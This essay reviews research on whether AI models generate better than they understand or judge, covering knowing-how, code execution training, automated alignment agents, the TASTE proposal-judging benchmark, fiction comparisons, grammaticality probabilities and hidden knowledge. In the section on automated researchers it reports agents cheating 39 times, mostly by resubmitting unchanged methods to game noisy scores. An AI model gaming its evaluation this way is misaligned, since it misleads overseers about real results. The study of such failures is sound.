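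The speaker and the chess player have a kind of knowledge that they can't put into words. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described it in a 1945 lecture, *Knowing How and Knowing That*, and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle opposed the view that acting intelligently means first considering a rule and then following it. A person can also consider a rule intelligently or stupidly, and if doing so intelligently required considering another rule, the process would never end. People must therefore sometimes be able to act intelligently without consulting a rule, and knowing how to do something can't consist entirely in knowing that certain things are true.

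Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued instead in *Knowing How* (2001) that "knowing how" is a kind of "knowing that". On their account, you know how to ride a bicycle when you know, of some way of riding, that it is a way for you to ride, and you grasp that way practically. You may still be unable to describe it. On either view, someone can know how to write a good sentence and fail to explain it.

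This partly defends a model that writes well and explains badly. It does not defend the models in the potemkin results, which defined concepts well and then misapplied them. If anything, those models had the knowing-that and lacked some of the knowing-how. Memorized phrases could be enough to give the definitions, which are common in textbooks and on websites, but probably not to produce new examples that meet unusual constraints. The models' partial success at those examples is therefore better evidence of understanding than their near-perfect definitions are.

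Ryle also did not count every reliable performance as knowing how. A well-drilled circus seal can do its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call it intelligent. A skilled person, by contrast, is ready to notice and correct lapses and can adapt to new circumstances. A chess player who couldn't explain her moves would still know how to play, but if she couldn't tell a blunder from a good move, even after seeing the result, she would be more like the seal. On this view, a model's failure to state a rule is weak evidence that it lacks know-how, and its failure to spot a wrong line in its own program is stronger evidence.

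Philosophers and computer scientists have not agreed on what "understanding" means, and the definition affects whether a model counts as understanding something. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) cites the view that understanding is the ability to use skills wisely and appropriately, so doing something correctly is not enough to show it. It also cites the opposite view, that statistical learning is understanding in any testable sense. Anyone who accepts the first view needs to define "appropriately" before counting a failed question against a model.

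### Whether generation depends on understanding

*The Generative AI Paradox* proposes that models' ability to generate is "not contingent upon" their ability to understand. This doesn't imply that they lack understanding. A pianist might know a great deal about harmony and still play a piece from muscle memory, so that forgetting the theory would not change her playing. If a model doesn't understand a program, its writing can't depend on understanding, but a model might also understand a program and write it without depending on that understanding.

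An experiment that Chen and colleagues cite comes close to directly testing whether generation depends on understanding, because it improved one kind of understanding in a model and then measured one kind of generation. Meta trained a small version of CWM on step-by-step records of programs running, which raised its accuracy at predicting the outputs of short functions from 44.6% to 73.9%. But after further training, it was no better at repairing real software, scoring 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.6% for the version trained without those records.

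This is good evidence for a narrow form of independence. Repairing software also involves finding the right file and working out what the user wants, and understanding better how short functions run may not help much with either. The result also counts against the claim that understanding was absent, since the trained model predicted most outputs correctly and still repaired no more software.

A procedure can make generation depend on this understanding. Maimon and colleagues had their trained version of CWM write a program, predict its output on the example tests, and then submit or revise it. It solved 63.2% of one set of contest problems this way, compared with 60.8% for a version trained only to solve problems. When the model saw the program's real outputs instead of its own predictions, it solved 65.3%. The same procedure lowered the scores of models without this training, by 10.6 points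 for Qwen3-32B and 4.8 points for the standard CWM. The researchers read through the attempts and found that these models struggled to predict the outputs and ignored the feedback.

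## Judging writing and research where there is no answer key

Running a program can show whether its output is right. Short stories and research plans have no such test, so knowledgeable people have to judge them. Taken together, two 2026 studies of AI safety research appear to show that models are much better at producing research than at evaluating it. In one, AI systems devised better methods than experienced researchers did. In the other, models choosing between research proposals agreed with researchers only slightly more often than chance.

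### Inventing methods with a score to aim at

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to fix ten faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results.

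A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so raising a benchmark from 40% to 70% would score 0.5. The agents aimed for a high geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose ideas. They submitted 30, covering seven of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On three of those faults, no human idea that preserved general abilities scored above zero.

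The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers never saw a result and couldn't revise their ideas, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault. Picking the highest of many noisy scores also overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and the scores had a random error of two points, the best would look about five points better than it was. Some agents tried to exploit this. In an earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, the team counted 39 cases of cheating, and in 26 of them an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Still, luck can't fully explain the agents' results, because the top method for every fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

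A large number of scored attempts can also make up for poor judgment. If only 2% of an agent's methods would beat the best human idea, and the agent can't tell which, it still has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 150 attempts (1 − 0.98^150). It can use the scores to pick out the good ideas afterwards, so it doesn't need to recognise them in advance. This may be why starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. An earlier project, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, relied on the same kind of search. After 800 hours of combined work, its agents reached 0.97 on a scale where 1 means matching a model trained on correct labels.

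### Choosing between proposals on sight

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment without this kind of feedback. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research, three for each of 45 questions that a researcher might raise. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner. Reading and discussion together took about ten minutes per proposal.

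The benchmark has 92 pairs of these proposals. In each pair, one researcher had given the two proposals scores at least two points apart and was strongly confident after the discussion. The model has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred. To estimate how well people would do, the team compared each label with scores from researchers who had rated the same proposals in a different discussion pair. Those researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time, over the 85 proposal pairs where a comparison was possible.

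Anthropic's Fable 5 did best of the 19 models, matching 60% of the labels. The standard error of that figure is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 92) ≈ 0.051

or about 5 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 50% to 70%. The true uncertainty is greater because the pairs overlap. They draw on only 50 proposals, and four of those appear in ten pairs each.

Singling out the best of 19 scores is also risky. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. The actual scores run from 41% to 60%, with a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5 points, which is very close to what guessing would produce.

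Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 did more than guess. Its accuracy rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. But it was the only model that improved in both formats, and both tests used the same 92 pairs.

Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the benchmark in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Guessing on 92 pairs gives a score between about 40% and 60% in 19 runs out of 20, so a score slightly under 50% wouldn't show that a model systematically prefers what researchers dislike. In the work on mathematical proofs, by contrast, stronger models were clearly better judges.

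### Whose judgment the benchmark measures

In comments on a LessWrong post about *TASTE*, one reader objected that the researchers could discuss their ratings while the models couldn't. Before discussion, researchers agreed with colleagues outside their pair only 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement rose clearly above chance, to 68%, only when they had discussed the proposals and felt strongly confident. The 77% figure also depends on the two-point difference in scores. The reader therefore questioned the conclusion that models judge worse than researchers do. One of the benchmark's creators replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. But he or she argued that a capable enough reasoning model should use extra thinking time more efficiently than a simple imitation of a discussion would.

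The labels also depend heavily on one person, who supplied 38 of the 92. In the main test, the models were told to set aside their own taste and predict the scores of the particular researcher behind each label, so the test partly measures how well they guess what someone else likes. When Baig and colleagues asked for the models' own opinions instead, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, Sonnet 5 fell from 52% to 46%, and Fable 5 stayed at 60%.

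The gap between models and people depends on which pairs are included. Excluding the four most repeated proposals leaves 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and the researchers about 70%, a difference well within the sampling error.

One bias explains much of the rest. In 18 of the 92 pairs, both proposals answered the same question. When Fable 5 could see the question, it chose the preferred proposal in only 31% of these pairs, compared with 69% of the other 74. Researchers chose it in 82% and 76% respectively, so these 18 pairs account for more than half of Fable 5's shortfall relative to researchers. The models' written justifications suggest that they often favoured whichever proposal answered the question better, although the instructions told both people and models not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on these pairs by an average of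 17 points.

The models may also have detected novelty but given it little weight. In a separate exercise, five models rated which proposal in each pair was more novel. Their ratings had correlations of 0.36 to 0.51 with the researchers' preferences. For most models, though, the novelty ratings had almost no correlation with the model's own choices, which followed its importance ratings much more closely. A model that picked the proposal it rated more novel would probably have matched the researchers more often. The models seem to have differed from the researchers more because they applied different criteria for what makes research worth doing than because they couldn't tell the proposals apart.

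### How expert disagreement limits the score

If experts often disagree, even a perfect judge can't match their labels every time. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that every expert picks it with the same probability p, and that experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts then agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the agreement rate is A, solving for p gives

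p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

A perfect judge always picks the better proposal, so it matches an expert's label exactly when the expert is right. Its expected score is therefore p. The table applies this to the agreement rates in TASTE and adds a judge that picks the better proposal 70% of the time.

| Researchers' preferences | Agreement | Score of a perfect judge | Score of a judge that is right 70% of the time |
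|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 53% | 62% | 55% |
| After discussion, strongly confident | 68% | 80% | 62% |
| Benchmark pairs, main estimate | 77% | 87% | 65% |
| Benchmark pairs, 50 checked directly | 83% | 91% | 66% |

Measured against the researchers' first impressions, a perfect judge would have scored only 62%, barely more than Fable 5 scored on the final benchmark. This shows why the filtering mattered, and also that a model could score above 77%. It could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other by avoiding the mistakes individual experts make.

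Noisy labels don't explain Fable 5's result, though. On the same assumptions, a score of 60% implies that it picked the better proposal about 64% of the time, compared with 87% for the researchers. More directly, Fable 5 scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the outside ratings supported the label.

The weakest assumption is that one proposal is always better. Baig and colleagues used a model to classify 129 disagreements from the recorded discussions. In 17% of them, a researcher had misread the proposal, the kind of mistake the formula describes. In 23%, the two sides had different expectations about how AI systems or techniques would behave, and later experiments might settle some of those. But in 21%, they gave different weight to importance, novelty and ease of completion. No experiment can settle how much novelty should count, so a model that disagrees with a researcher about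 that hasn't necessarily judged badly.

### Why the two results don't add up to a reversal

The agents had to improve scores on known benchmarks, while the judges had to predict which proposal would appeal to a researcher. The agents could also test about 150 ideas per fault, but the judges saw no results. To compare the two abilities fairly, researchers would need to give the agents a single attempt with no score, or let the judges see some experiments before choosing.

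A human-relative reversal also requires the model to generate as well as the people it is compared with, and the evidence on proposals suggests that it does not. The researchers rated Opus 4.6's proposals on a scale where 3 meant the level of a research fellow and 5 the level of an experienced full-time researcher. Of their 1,071 ratings, 49% were a 1 or 2 and only 2% were a 5. In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues picked two of 40 AI-written proposals and entered them in a real selection round for a fellowship programme without telling the selectors. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last.

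More recent models also fall short of people on some open-ended work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Models can show good research judgment when experiments give them feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems and measured how efficiently they chose experiments. A separate coding agent ran the experiments so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each problem, meaning it needed less than half as much compute to reach the same score. The estimate is rough because there were only eight problems (95% range 1.15 to 4.37).

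This is hard to reconcile with a general weakness in research judgment, since choosing the next experiment and interpreting the last one both require such judgment. But Sherburn supplied the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test the choice of what to work on, which is a large part of what TASTE measures. Opus 5.5 is also newer than any of the 19 models in the original TASTE results.

### Fiction and the judge's own taste

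Creative writing lacks even the benchmark scores that safety research can sometimes use. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers from master of fine arts (MFA) programmes competed with three language models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 experts and 131 lay readers compared the results in pairs without knowing who had written what.

When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of comparisons. After the models were trained further on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62% of comparisons. The lay readers preferred the AI writing in both cases, much as crowd workers had often preferred GPT-4's text in 2023. So whether the prompted models wrote better than trained writers depends on whether experts or lay readers are judging.

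The 62% doesn't show how often the experts agreed. At one extreme, they could have been unanimous on every pair, with the AI passage winning 62% of the pairs. At the other, they could have split 62 to 38 for the AI passage on every pair, in which case two experts would have agreed only 53% of the time (0.62² + 0.38²). A perfect predictor of the majority view would score 100% against individual experts in the first case and 62% in the second. An AI judge's score on these pairs would mean little unless we knew which case was closer to the truth.

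Experts can agree on which of two passages is better. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) includes two imitations of the novelist Tony Tulathimutte, and all three MFA-trained readers preferred the one by a fine-tuned model. One found it heavily stylised but thought it set up its central disappointment more effectively and ended better. A single example can't show how common such agreement is.

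These comparisons measure how well models write and what people like, so they can't show a reversal unless models also judge the same passages. Even then, a model's bias toward prose like its own could distort the result. A judge that always picked the AI passage would agree with the experts 17% of the time on Chakrabarty and Dhillon's prompted pairs, far below chance, and 62% of the time on the fine-tuned pairs, slightly above Fable 5's score on research proposals. Neither score would measure its ability to judge writing. The 2023 summary test had a similar weakness, since GPT-4 had written every wrong option.

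A judge that always picks the AI passage would get a balanced accuracy of 50% in both versions of the test, no better than guessing, because it would be right on every pair where experts preferred the AI passage and none where they preferred the human one. A judge with a milder bias towards AI prose and some discernment would score above 50%.

Another solution is to compare only texts by the same author. TASTE does this, since Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, but Opus 4.6 also helped to select them. It wrote 80 proposals for each question and graded them to choose 20. An agent running on the same model then chose the final three, with some human feedback. This selection probably removed many proposals that a model could easily recognise as weak. The remaining pairs may therefore be especially hard for models that judge as Opus 4.6 does, and easier for researchers who notice different flaws.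 Adding some rejected proposals to the benchmark would show how much of the models' poor performance comes from the selection.

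## What a model says about a sentence and the probability it assigns

A model that misjudges a research proposal may lack the knowledge to judge it, or may have the knowledge and still answer badly. With grammar, researchers can often tell which is the case, because they can measure which of two sentences the model assigns a higher probability without asking it anything.

### Two ways to get a verdict

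Take the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". In direct probability measurement, researchers feed each sentence to the model and add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to each word in turn. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Here are some invented figures for one model:

| Part of the sentence | With "has" | With "have" |
|---|---|---|
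| "Every child" | −9.0 | −9.0 |
| "has" or "have" | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| "studied" | −6.5 | −6.0 |
| Total | −17.5 | −20.0 |

The totals differ by 2.5, so the correct sentence is about 12 times as probable (e^2.5 ≈ 12).

The other method is to show the model both sentences and ask which is better English, "1" or "2". Suppose "has" comes first, and the model gives "1" a probability of 30% and "2" a probability of 70%. It has picked the wrong sentence, but it might just favour the answer "2". The researchers therefore swap the sentences and ask again. This time the model gives "1" 45% and "2" 55%, so it picks the right sentence. The average log-odds in favour of "has" are

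½ × [ln(0.30/0.70) + ln(0.55/0.45)] ≈ −0.32

The result is negative, so the model's answers lean towards "have" even after correcting for order. This model is 12 times as likely to write the correct sentence as the incorrect one, but slightly favours the incorrect one when asked.

Hu and Levy compared the two methods in 2023 on six models, all now long out of date: three sizes of Google's Flan-T5 and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The models had a different task in each of four experiments: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing between a plausible and an implausible last word ("arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judging single sentences, and choosing the better of two sentences. Each experiment used three styles of prompt: a simple question, an instruction to a "helpful writing assistant", and a longer question that put more text between the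 sentence and the answer.

Measuring a model's probabilities directly nearly always worked as well as asking the model, or better. One of the few exceptions was the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when it received the instruction. The two methods also agreed less as the task and the wording moved further from plain next-word prediction, which suggests that answering the question takes some additional ability.

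The single-sentence experiment favoured direct measurement, because it compared both sentences in a pair while the question included only one. When the question included both, accuracy rose for every model that had scored above chance.

### The dispute over grammaticality judgments

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked two versions of GPT-3 and an early ChatGPT directly whether sentences were grammatically correct. They used 80 sentences, half of them grammatical, and asked about each one ten times. The models were right 57% of the time and answered "yes" 75% of the time, which implies that they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and two-thirds of the ungrammatical ones. On average, nearly two of the ten answers to a sentence differed from the more common answer. Dentella and colleagues argue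 that anyone who has learned a rule of grammar should recognise violations of it consistently, so these results cast doubt on the claim that models have human-like competence.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They paired each sentence with one that differed only in the relevant point of grammar, then compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models had perfect or near-perfect scores on seven of the eight constructions. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another. One test sentence about a stolen trophy contains a clause about an athlete, which contains a clause about a restaurant. The verb "won" is missing, but the omission is easy to overlook. People scored only 47% on this construction, slightly below chance.

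The original test had also let models reply freely, while people had to press one of two keys. When Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in three of the four models they tried. The two older models still performed near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

Some of the human "errors" were probably real differences in how people speak. The answer key marked sentences such as "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the human participants accepted them. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 knew English better than its speakers, but it does show that much of the original failure came from the instructions and the age of the models.

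In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) object that comparing probabilities replaces an absolute judgment of one sentence with a relative judgment of two. People can reject a bad sentence without seeing a better version. Leivada and others have also argued that if probability reveals grammaticality, some probability cut-off should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

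### Why no cut-off works

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why one shouldn't expect such a cut-off. A sentence's probability depends on how likely anyone is to express its message, as well as on its grammar. Let ε be the small chance of making an error while expressing a message, and K the number of different errors one could make. In simplified form,

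P(correct sentence) ≈ P(message) × (1 − ε)

P(sentence with one particular error) ≈ P(message) × ε/K

If two sentences have the same message but one contains an error, dividing one sentence's probability by the other's cancels the probability of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. This is why researchers use closely matched pairs.

If two sentences aren't matched in content, their probabilities can depend more on content than on grammar. A model could reasonably give the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because few sentences are about anyone called Cordelia. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people usually write about a single moon.

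Length and word choice have similar effects. Each extra word multiplies the probability by a number below one, and a rare word lowers it more than a common one. A long, correct sentence can therefore be far less probable than a short, incorrect one. No cut-off on raw probability could include every grammatical sentence. There is no limit to the number of grammatical sentences, but the probabilities of all sentences add up to at most 1, so no more than a million sentences can each have a probability above one in a million.

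Hu, Wilcox and colleagues tested this on English sentences with GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, using raw probability and several scores that adjust for length or word frequency. When they pooled all the sentences, none of these scores ranked a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one more than 75% of the time. Within matched pairs, the models gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability about 80% of the time. That is only modestly better than the best adjusted score, and the remaining 20% or so of pairs could reflect real gaps in the models' grammar as well as bad matching.

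The lack of a cut-off is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't know grammar. Researchers need a comparison because of how they measure, but this doesn't show that the model needs one too. GPT-4's answers about single sentences are better evidence of whether a model does.

### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguish *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it under particular conditions. Someone who loses track of a long sentence usually knows the grammar but can't hold the whole sentence in memory. Hu and Levy suggest applying the distinction to models, treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as competence and its answers to questions as performance. A model trained on text that never included the word "grammatical" could learn every rule of English and still be unable to answer "Is this sentence grammatical?"

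The linguist Roni Katzir rejects the distinction between competence and performance for models. In a passage that Hu and Levy quote, he argues that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so its failures are failures of competence. People can recover from a misreading if they have more time, but Katzir argues that extra time and resources are "of no use" to a model. Dentella and colleagues similarly argue that models' judgments should be at least as stable as people's, because models don't get tired or distracted.

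Katzir's point about time no longer holds, because reasoning models often do better when they write out more reasoning steps. The argument about stability leaves out random sampling. Under default settings, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 80% will usually answer "no" about twice in ten tries, even though the model hasn't changed.

Katzir's objection has a stronger version. The answer "yes" is also a next word with a probability, so both methods measure outputs of the same system, and it isn't obvious why one output should count as what the model has learned. The best reply is that the two outputs support different conclusions. A model can answer the question wrongly for many reasons, so a wrong answer is weak evidence that it hasn't learned the grammar. But it is good evidence that the model can't be trusted to answer questions about grammar, which matters more to someone using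 it as a proofreader.

### Whether models can report their own probabilities

If asking a model gave access to its probabilities, its answers should predict those probabilities better than they predict another model's. Song and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar models, including versions of OLMo that differed only in their random starting point, and found that a model's answers predicted the other model's probabilities about as well as its own. The same was true when the models chose between possible next words.

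The correlations between answers and probabilities were also low, never above about 0.25 for grammar, partly because the researchers left out sentence pairs on which nearly all the models gave the same answer. Overall agreement between the two methods was weak, at about 0.25 after correcting for chance. For example, if each method picked the wrong sentence in 10 of 100 pairs, this level of agreement would mean that they were both wrong on only about three pairs, compared with about one if their errors were unrelated.

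In these experiments, direct measurement was better for models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but larger models were more accurate when asked. This also limits Hu and Levy's conclusion that direct measurement is usually better, and it fits the idea that the extra demands of answering a question mainly hold back small models.

Training might teach a model to report on itself. In *Looking Inward* (2024), models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than other models trained on the same facts could predict it. Song and colleagues note that the experiment did not fully control for how similar the models were. *Looking Inward* also reports that, even after this training, the models tended to fail at predicting long responses and had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers.

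### Right answers that models rank first but never give

Researchers have found factual knowledge in models that appears in neither their answers nor their judgments of answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. Each model answered every question 1,000 times, and the researchers added the correct answer to the set if it never came up.

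They then scored the candidates in several ways. One score was the probability of generating the answer, and another was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. A third came from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal activity. They measured knowledge as the share of right-wrong answer pairs in which the right answer scored higher.

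For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
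| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The same order held across the whole study. The probability of "True" ranked answers better in every test than the probability of generating them did, and the probe did better still. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best method that didn't use the model's internal activity, though the advantage was 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma.

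These models therefore evaluated better than they generated, as is usual. The result seems to conflict with Hu and Levy's, since asking the model worked better here than reading off the answer's probability. The likely reason is that the candidate answers weren't matched. "Volvo Buses" is an unusual way to answer the question and competes with the simpler "Volvo", so its probability can be low even if the model has learned the fact.

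On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked a right answer above every wrong one even though the model never generated a right answer in 1,000 tries. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would be absent from all 1,000 tries only about 5% of the time (0.997^1000 ≈ 0.05), so most of these answers were probably rarer than that.

The facts needed to answer the test questions must have come from the model, because the probe's training questions didn't reveal them. Some of the probe's skill did come from its training, where it learned to separate right answers from wrong ones using other questions with marked answers. The probe is also unlikely to have just favoured probable answers, because it would then have given low ranks to answers the model never generated.

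However, ranking an answer first is easier than judging whether it is right. The probe gave "Volvo Buses" only 0.465, so a cutoff of 0.5 would have rejected all six candidates. Choosing the answer with the highest probe score raised average accuracy only from 21% to 24%. Accuracy would have reached 32% if the models' answers had always included the right one.

### Training a model to agree with itself

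Researchers have also tried to make a model's answers and verdicts agree. Li and colleagues measured how often models agree with their own answers and found that consistency depended heavily on the task. GPT-4 was consistent 95% of the time on trivia but only 52%, about chance, when its instructions combined a persona with a conflicting task.

One way to make a model's answers and verdicts agree more often is to have it answer questions and judge its answers, train it only on the cases where the two agree, and repeat. This raised the consistency of Alpaca-30B, an early open model, from 60% to 93%. It also improved the model's answers by about 15% and its verdicts by about 6%, without any labeled examples. The method works because an answer is more likely to be right when the model also approves it. But when a model approves its own wrong answer, the training reinforces the mistake.

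Li and colleagues checked only answers that the model had produced, but a model used as a judge must also assess answers it would rarely give. In *RankAlign*, Rodriguez and colleagues therefore measured consistency across a whole set of candidate answers. They calculated the correlation between the model's log-odds of generating each candidate and its log-odds of answering "Yes" when asked about it. Their training method adjusts the model's verdicts so that they rank candidates in the same order as its generation probabilities.

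They report that this closes the gap by 31.8% on average, meaning that the correlation rose by 31.8 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. For Gemma-2-2B on questions such as whether olives are fruit, the correlation rose from 76 to 94, which closed about three-quarters of the gap to 100.

But a model can become more consistent and less accurate at the same time. On trivia, training raised Gemma's correlation from 19 to 57 but cut the share of correct answers it accepted from 64% to 40%. Correct answers also fell a long way in its generation ranking. The method had little effect on how well the Llama models ranked correct trivia answers.

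Perfect correlation between a model's judgments and its probabilities isn't a sensible goal. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good judge should accept both, but most people would say "heart attack". Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* by also asking the model for a wrong answer. If an answer is likely even then, part of its probability comes from being a common phrase.

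Let v be the probability, according to the model, that an answer is right. Let a be how readily the model uses that phrase as a right answer if it is right, and b how readily it uses it as a wrong answer if it is wrong. Then

P(answer when asked for a right one) = v × a

P(answer when asked for a wrong one) = (1 − v) × b

Dividing the first by the second gives v/(1 − v) × a/b. If a and b are equal, they cancel, leaving the odds that the answer is right. Here is an example with invented figures:

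| Answer | Asked for a right answer | Asked for a wrong answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 50% | 0.5% | 100 |
| Myocardial infarction | 5% | 0.05% | 100 |
| Stroke | 10% | 20% | 0.5 |

The uncorrected probability of "stroke" is higher than that of "myocardial infarction". The ratios for the two right answers are equal, and far higher than the ratio for "stroke". Researchers can't easily check whether a and b are equal in practice, and models get little training in giving wrong answers on request.

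Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues first applied the correction to Gemma-2-9B without new training, on tasks with strict instructions. The model's probabilities ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 57.5% of the time before the correction and 64.5% after it. A simpler correction, which compares the response's probability with its probability without the question, reached 81%. However, in a test on the larger Gemma-4-31B, the simpler correction lowered the correlation with the model's verdicts on programming tasks from 34 to 22.

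Training with corrected scores then raised the correlation by up to 27 points over the next-best method. But the version that prompts for wrong answers did worse than the untrained Gemma-2-9B at ranking responses to the strict instructions. The researchers measured only how models rank responses supplied to them, so it isn't clear whether the training improves the answers models generate.

### Essays and proofs

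A model's probabilities can show that it has learned a rule of grammar even though it answers questions about the rule badly. Together with the model's internal activity, they can show that it has stored a short fact it fails to produce. They are much less useful for longer work, because two essays or proofs usually differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

In one of the strict-instruction tasks, the model had to write an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. An email with too few placeholders had a higher probability than one that followed the instruction, partly because it was short and generic. The model judged the emails more accurately when asked directly. Uncorrected probabilities were close to chance across these tasks, so relying on them would have made the model look like a worse judge.

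The problem gets worse with length. Suppose a proof of 1,000 tokens has one wrong sign, which lowers its log probability by 3, and harmless differences in wording shift the log probability of each token by about 1 in either direction. If those shifts are independent, their sum is typically about √1000 ≈ 32, about ten times the effect of the error. Researchers could remove this noise by comparing the proof with a copy that differed only in that sign, as they do with "has" and "have", but they would need to know where the error was to make the copy.

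## Image generation and visual understanding

In 2023, the programs that generated images were separate from the programs that interpreted them, so *The Generative AI Paradox* had to pair Midjourney with CLIP. A *unified multimodal model* does both, which lets researchers test whether a single model generates images well but interprets them poorly. Unified models usually answer a question in words more reliably than they draw the answer. But their image-generating components keep visual detail that their question-answering components lose, and researchers have recovered some of that detail.

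### How one model reads and draws

Most unified models encode images in two ways. To answer questions about a picture, the model uses an encoder such as CLIP or SigLIP, which was trained to match pictures with captions. It produces a grid of features that are close to the meanings of words and discards much of what a caption wouldn't mention. Drawing requires exact edges, textures and positions, so the model uses a different code for it, usually from an autoencoder, a network trained to compress a picture and rebuild it almost unchanged. *What Generation Knows* (Ru, Lian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two codes in BAGEL, an open model from 2025. The code for answering questions was a 16×16 grid of features, and the code for drawing was a 32×32 grid.

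Developers connect understanding and generation in various ways. BAGEL has separate sets of weights for each. *Steering Visual Generation in Unified Multimodal Models with Understanding Supervision* (2026) explains that information in such designs flows only from understanding to generation. Other models attach an image generator to a language model through a narrow interface. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *GIR-Bench* that UniWorld-V1 and UniPic2 are both built on a frozen copy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an existing question-answering model. Comparing understanding and generation in those two models is much like comparing two separate systems, as researchers did in 2023.

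### The same question in words and in pictures

*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) introduces GapEval, a set of 646 questions that a model can answer in either text or an image. One asks which animal is common in cancer research because it is genetically similar to humans, and the model must either write "mouse" or draw one. In the counting questions, the model is shown, for example, three ducks and two birds and has to swap the numbers. GPT-5-mini marked each answer right or wrong and agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 200.

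The table gives the percentage of correct answers in words, then in pictures, for four of the 11 unified models. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may draw much better.

| Model | World knowledge | Counting | Following instructions | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 95.91 / 68.03 | 25.00 / 10.00 | 95.74 / 90.43 | 73.02 / 56.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 94.55 / 62.58 | 19.00 / 1.00 | 73.40 / 77.66 | 61.32 / 30.50 |
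| BAGEL | 88.17 / 58.50 | 17.00 / 8.40 | 59.15 / 75.74 | 35.67 / 5.38 |
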